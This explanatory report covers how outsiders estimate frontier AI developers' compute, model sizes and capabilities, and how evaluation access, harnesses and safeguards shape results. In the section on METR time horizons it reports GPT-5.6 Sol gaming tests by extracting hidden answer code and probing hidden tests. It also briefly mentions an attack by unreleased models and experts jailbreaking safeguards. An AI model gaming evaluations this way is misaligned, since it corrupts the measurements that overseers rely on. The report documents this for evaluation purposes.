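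Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they could be. Nine times out of ten, it expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the nine-in-ten range runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a nearly thousandfold spread. That is much wider than the gap between Epoch's figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which differ by a factor of about 67.

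### Evidence about chips and buildings

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these reports and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each company has sold. To compare different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. Chip counts alone can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

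Chips take time to install, so the number sold exceeds the number running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported an installation time of about three months and later cut it to weeks.

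Smuggling can also leave traces in trade data. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, although customs figures don't show who received them.

A company's filings sometimes reveal more than it intended. Meta had agreed to rent $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave, but outsiders didn't know how much it was using by early 2026. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter showed revenue of about $2 billion, with 45% from one customer, 20% from another, and no other customer above 10%. Epoch AI identifies the two large customers as Microsoft and OpenAI. If that is right, Meta was spending less than $200 million a quarter, at most about a third of the full rate under its contract.

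Building permits and satellite images help outsiders estimate how much power a data centre can use. Most data centres need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the generators and their capacity. However, some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup power than they use at their peak.

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But they misidentified the equipment at a Microsoft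 site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size. Epoch AI now expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch's list of data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

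Finding out who uses a site is even harder, because rental deals are often secret. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its own models. Outsiders knew because the companies announced the deal; satellite photographs would not have shown which company was using the building.

Executives' remarks fill some gaps, though some are more useful than others. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Google's finance chief said that roughly half of the company's computing for machine learning served its cloud business. Mark Zuckerberg's promise to give Meta's researchers "by far the greatest compute per researcher" is less useful because outsiders don't know how many people Meta counts as researchers or which computing he meant.

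### Who uses the chips?

In September 2026, Epoch AI combined this evidence to estimate how much computing power five developers use, whether owned or rented (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The estimates are for December 2025 and cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
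| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images |

Epoch calculates the intervals by simulation. Its researchers choose a range of plausible values for each uncertain input, such as the time it takes to install chips. A program then repeatedly draws a value for every input and calculates the total. The central estimate is the median of these totals, and the interval covers the middle 90%. Epoch acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that some of the ranges involve guesswork.

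OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch put a 90% probability on these figures covering only computing equipment, rather than whole buildings, including cooling.

The number of chips that 1.9 gigawatts can run depends on the type of chip. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of about 2.5 H100s. OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it had used only H100s, and about 2.3 million if it had used only the newer chips. OpenAI has not disclosed its mix, so Epoch assumed that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time.

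To check its power-based estimate, Epoch AI made another from news reports that OpenAI had spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, this implied 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the power-based figure. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Epoch trusts the power figures more, because a year's total spending doesn't show how many chips a company was renting in December.

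The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. As a rival, OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look short of computing power. News reports put Anthropic's spending at only 42% of OpenAI's, although cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain why that share is lower. The best physical evidence is a site in Indiana that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic. Epoch estimates that the site held the equivalent of 470,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's total was probably well above that.

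The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the least reliable because outsiders can estimate how many chips the parent companies own, but not how many are used for frontier AI rather than for choosing advertisements or recommending videos. Epoch calls its range for Meta's lab "vibe-sy" and its range for DeepMind's share in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess". The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power. Outsiders can be much more confident that OpenAI had more than SpaceXAI.

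### How much goes into the final training run?

A developer uses only a small part of its computing power to train the models it releases. Before the final training run, it tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, gave outsiders a rare chance to measure the difference when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their listing documents disclosed how much they had spent on computing for research and development over a year, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate the training compute of each one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted that compute into money:

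cost = FLOP / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates use computing prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and compare each year's spending with the models released about one quarter later. They put final training runs at 22.6% of research and development spending on computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch had earlier estimated 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

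These percentages are rough. MiniMax did not disclose enough to precisely estimate the compute for its video model Hailuo 02, which may account for about 40% of the company's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the company's research spending still includes the work on them. The percentages also measure money, and final runs get more operations per dollar than experiments because researchers keep the chips busier. Still, all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final runs, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

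In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving customers. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's computing, split among several models. So someone who knew the exact size of OpenAI's fleet would still know very little about the training of any one model.

### Estimating a model's size

Outsiders can estimate a rough upper limit on a model's size from its price. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each prompt token it processes. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 35% of its 8-bit peak, one dollar buys about 1.25 × 10^18 operations. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would pay for about 10^13 operations per token. If OpenAI isn't selling at a loss, the model has at most about 5 trillion active parameters.

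The real number could be much lower, because the price includes profit. A profit margin of 40% lowers the limit to 3 trillion, and a margin of 80% lowers it to 1 trillion. Newer chips that do more work per dollar would raise the limit. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size, as when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by a fifth.

Outsiders can also use response speed to estimate the most active parameters a model could have. To write each new token, the chips must read all of those parameters from memory. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If they write 100 tokens a second for a single user and each parameter takes up one byte, the model can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips reads more than 20 times as fast, so at the same speed the limit would be almost 6 trillion. Developers also speed up a large model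 by having a small one draft several tokens ahead, which the large one then checks together. Outsiders seldom know which hardware or shortcuts a developer uses, so they can't conclude from speed alone that a model is small.

Some people guess a model's total size from the memory of the chips it probably runs on. From this method, a commenter under the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* suggested about 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos and 6 to 7 trillion for OpenAI's Spud, later GPT-5.5. The number of active parameters can't be worked out this way. If one parameter in eight were active, as people believe was roughly the case for GPT-4, a 10-trillion-parameter model would use 1.25 trillion per token. If one in thirty were active, as in the open model Kimi K2, it would use about 330 billion. Estimates of its training compute would differ almost fourfold between these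 two cases.

In 2024 researchers found a way to directly measure the width of a model whose internals are secret. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every possible next token. The model's width, d, is the length of that internal list. The model can produce at most d independent lists of scores, and any other list is a combination of those. The researchers collected thousands of score lists through the companies' paid interfaces and counted how many were independent, which gave them the width of several OpenAI models at little cost.

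OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the features that had made this possible, which let users see some of the scores and adjust them. Even a correct width leaves much unknown. For a standard model,

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × d²

A model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers has about 6.4 billion parameters. But the method doesn't reveal the number of layers, and a mixture-of-experts model can have many times more parameters at the same width.

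### Estimates for the models of 2026

No credible outside estimate of training compute seems to exist for any named closed frontier model released in 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. For GPT-6 Astra, estimates based on fleet size or price could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

The best evidence so far came from a developer, Anthropic, which disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many considerably less (reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had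 advanced the frontier.

Anthropic had already corrected outsiders in early 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). The two statements are consistent, since $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s using 16-bit numbers, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the new figure, and a company benefits from appearing efficient. But McCandlish conceded that disclosing it would help competitors. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* adds that Anthropic wants regulators to use a lower threshold, which McCandlish expects would bring more of its own models under regulation. The larger problem is that the statement covers only "most" Claude models. As a reply to backslashN points out, Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable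 models, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

If the claim is true, the size of a developer's fleet is an even worse guide to its training runs than the Chinese listing documents suggested. The fleet Epoch attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half at 35% of its 8-bit peak. Outsiders who watched Anthropic's data centres fill up could reasonably have assumed that its training runs were growing just as fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. So few developers publish their compute that nobody can count these models, but Anthropic's figure is a reason to suspect that 30 is too high.

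McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Satellite images don't show these, but two developers have begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, which partly reflects them. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's latest models.

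Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores the reinforcement learning done in post-training. His comparison uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
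| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pre-training loss doesn't reflect the large gain from GPT-4o to o1, and by that measure GPT-4.5 ranks ahead of both reasoning models. In early 2025, an outsider with perfect information about pre-training would therefore have ranked OpenAI's models in the wrong order.

Estimates of total computing power are more useful for other questions. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of the two years to December 2025, and its computing power grew about 17-fold over the period because its chips also improved. A company can hardly conceal growth on that scale from its suppliers, landlords and local grid operator. Total computing power also limits how many copies of a model a developer can run at once. This matters for projects like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which used 10,000 agents.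 Estimates of the total can also show that a company has too few chips for a very large training run.

To connect a developer's total computing power with particular models, outsiders would need to know how the developer divides it among research, final training runs and serving customers. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures, so that the public would not have to rely on its word alone.

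## How do outside evaluators measure capability, and how do developers' choices affect the result?

Training compute is at best an indirect guide to a model's abilities, so outsiders prefer to test the model itself. Before release, they can do this only with the developer's help. The developer chooses which version they get, how long they can use it, and often what they may publish about it.

### Four levels of access

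Anyone who pays for a released model can test it. These public testers can repeat one another's work and publish what they like, which makes their results the easiest to check. But they cannot start until the model is released, and they get it with its safeguards on, so on dangerous subjects they may measure how often it refuses rather than what it can do.

Some evaluators get early access under an agreement. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models. These evaluators can have results ready on release day, but the developer may limit what they say. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote.

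A developer may also supply a version without safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's unedited reasoning (its raw chain of thought). Evaluators can search that reasoning for signs of cheating or statements that the task might be a test.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes their access as comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training and question the staff. They can also measure internal models that other outsiders cannot access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because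 that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but a test just before release probably could not have prevented an attack by unreleased models.

### How long do evaluators get before release?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access periods that developers and evaluators have made public. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, but it quotes the original documents.

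| Model | Evaluator | Documented period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card |
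| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, with two earlier versions | System card |

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon, so a week is barely enough for one measurement and leaves no time to investigate an unexpected result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close to that.

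A short testing period can limit what an outside evaluator is able to conclude, as Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

These figures may not be typical, because many developers use outside testers but never publish how long the testers had. Published figures can also conflict, as those for o3 do, perhaps because OpenAI counted days of testing and METR counted the whole project.

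### What became of the September 2026 pledges?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic has largely done this with one evaluator, but OpenAI has so far offered less than Altman promised.

The consultancy Accenture was an odd choice as Anthropic's first partner for an independent check. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

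The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, so even these evaluators may not learn how large a model is. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

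METR began studying data inside Anthropic on 12 August and published a report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own combined benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

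Public testers could not have produced that estimate, because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could still claim that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. But the newest internal models did not change the figure much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the difference from 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

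METR had access to Anthropic's staff as well as scores. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a person can work faster without the whole company doing so. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

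OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

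Forecasters will probably learn little from these pilots. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will look for hidden misbehaviour and test OpenAI's safeguards, but none is assigned to measure how fast capabilities are advancing. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

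Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk, and staff may hesitate to do so. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak.

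### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are hard to relate to human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

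The model then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, and chooses that software after trials on a separate, smaller set of tasks. People and programs check the runs for cheating.

Finally METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

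Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7, it should succeed on about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, but METR gets each task's difficulty from human times, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores.

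A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

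METR's human times are probably longer than the same tasks would take in ordinary work, because the people it paid were new to each project. An experienced employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

### Why does the measurement fail for the best models?

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model solves nearly every task in the collection, the right-hand side of the curve has almost no data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

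METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long those would take a person. By comparison, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, ran from 75 to 350 minutes, less than a fivefold range.

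GPT-5.6 Sol added a different difficulty because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
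|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the rule for scoring cheating. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for breaking the test. Leaving out the affected runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

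METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR responded by adding harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

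In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Astra seems to have reached that higher figure weeks before the year ended. The comparison is loose, however, because she made her forecast when METR was using the older tasks.

The November update also included tasks that a program cannot easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a single time horizon does not apply to every task that takes a person that many hours.

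Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He uses OpenAI's data on its staff's own work. From June to October, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time in this data grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His evidence is closer to real work than METR's tests are, but employees choose which tasks to give a model and may attempt harder ones as it improves, so the figures are hard to compare from month to month. METR accepts part of the criticism and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

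### Testing software

A harness is the software that passes a model each task, carries out its actions, and determines what it can remember from one step to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, the choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

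| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Its best run on the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

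Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had done the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than 13 times. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), published before Astra's release, reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A model built to use its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage if the harness discards it, and customers can turn both settings on. ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard score, which is better for comparing developers,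 and the adapter score, which is a better guide to what a customer can get.

### Private trials on ranking sites

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. The site's 2024 policy, which Willison (2024) quotes, let developers test unreleased models anonymously. A developer could submit several versions and release the one voters liked best.

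In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before releasing Llama 4. They argued that private testing favoured large developers, who could submit many versions and withhold the bad results.

Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 versions of equal quality, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. On the site's scale, 20 points is the difference between winning 50% and 53% of comparisons, which can move a model up several places when the leading models are close together.

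LMArena replied that the paper contained errors, that any developer could submit models, and that it published scores only for the versions developers released. New votes would gradually remove 20 points gained by luck, but not a real advantage in pleasing voters. A developer that tries 27 versions can find one whose tone or layout people like, even if it is no better at difficult work. LMArena declined to publish scores for unreleased versions because the public could not test them, but it agreed to change how it chose which models to show people.

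The version of a model that a developer submits for testing can rank far above the version it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised that an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which it had tuned for conversation, ranked second on LMArena. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its rules to make results fair and reproducible.

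### Tested and released versions

A developer can also announce a score for one version of a model and sell another. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

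The two tests differed in that OpenAI had used more computing for its highest result and Epoch used a newer set of problems. An OpenAI employee also said the company had optimised the public model for everyday use and speed. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch's result, from a run with less computing. The 25% was therefore a real result, but customers who expected it from the product were disappointed. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle test, the preview version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more, while the released o3 scored about 53% at its medium setting.

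Outside evaluators who get early access may test a different version of a model from the one released. OpenAI wrote in a survey response collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. METR had access only to an earlier version of GPT-4.5. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before the launch, which left OpenAI time to change the model.

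### Safeguards that lower the score

Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. Both lower a model's score on tests of cyberattack skills without making the underlying model less capable.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tries to separate a model's capability from the effect of its safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had given British and American government testers models in configurations ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards. By comparing these, testers can see how much of a low score comes from the model's limits and how much from its safeguards.

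The institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. If the public versions of the newer models had refused four-fifths of these tasks, regardless of difficulty, they would have completed only about a tenth (0.5 × 0.2), and someone testing those versions would have seen no progress in almost two years.

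Testers who have only the public version can try to trick it into answering, but this is getting harder. In the same report, the institute said its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Better safeguards are good for public safety, but they make independent testers more dependent on developers for an unprotected version.

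### Which results can outsiders compare over time?

Comparisons are safest when outsiders run the tests on released models, with the same tasks, software and scoring rules. ARC Prize's Standard harness meets these conditions. METR's horizons nearly meet them for models with horizons well below 16 hours, provided readers compare values from the same collection of tasks and the same edition, because METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026. By early September METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it cautions readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

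Developers can interrupt even this kind of series by withdrawing old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer run it on newer tests. Anyone who saved a model with downloadable weights can rerun it years later, so evaluators can use such models as fixed reference points when they replace their tasks.

Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to measure internal models, unprotected versions and raw reasoning, and the terms can change from one study to the next. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March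 2026)*, although forecasters would want those comparisons.

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a trend line that includes unreleased models. To extend it, METR would need to repeat the measurement with the same index and similar access, and Anthropic would have to let METR publish more of the evidence. METR would also need access to equivalent records at OpenAI to compare the two companies' pace, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November do not cover those records.

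## What must developers report by law, and how much of it reaches the public?

Outside evaluators such as METR can study unreleased models only on terms the developer accepts, but a law can require the developer to report. By December 2026 California and the European Union had such laws in force, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois was phasing in its own. All four laws require developers to tell governments more than they tell the public, and they require the least public disclosure about models that developers never release.

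### The four laws

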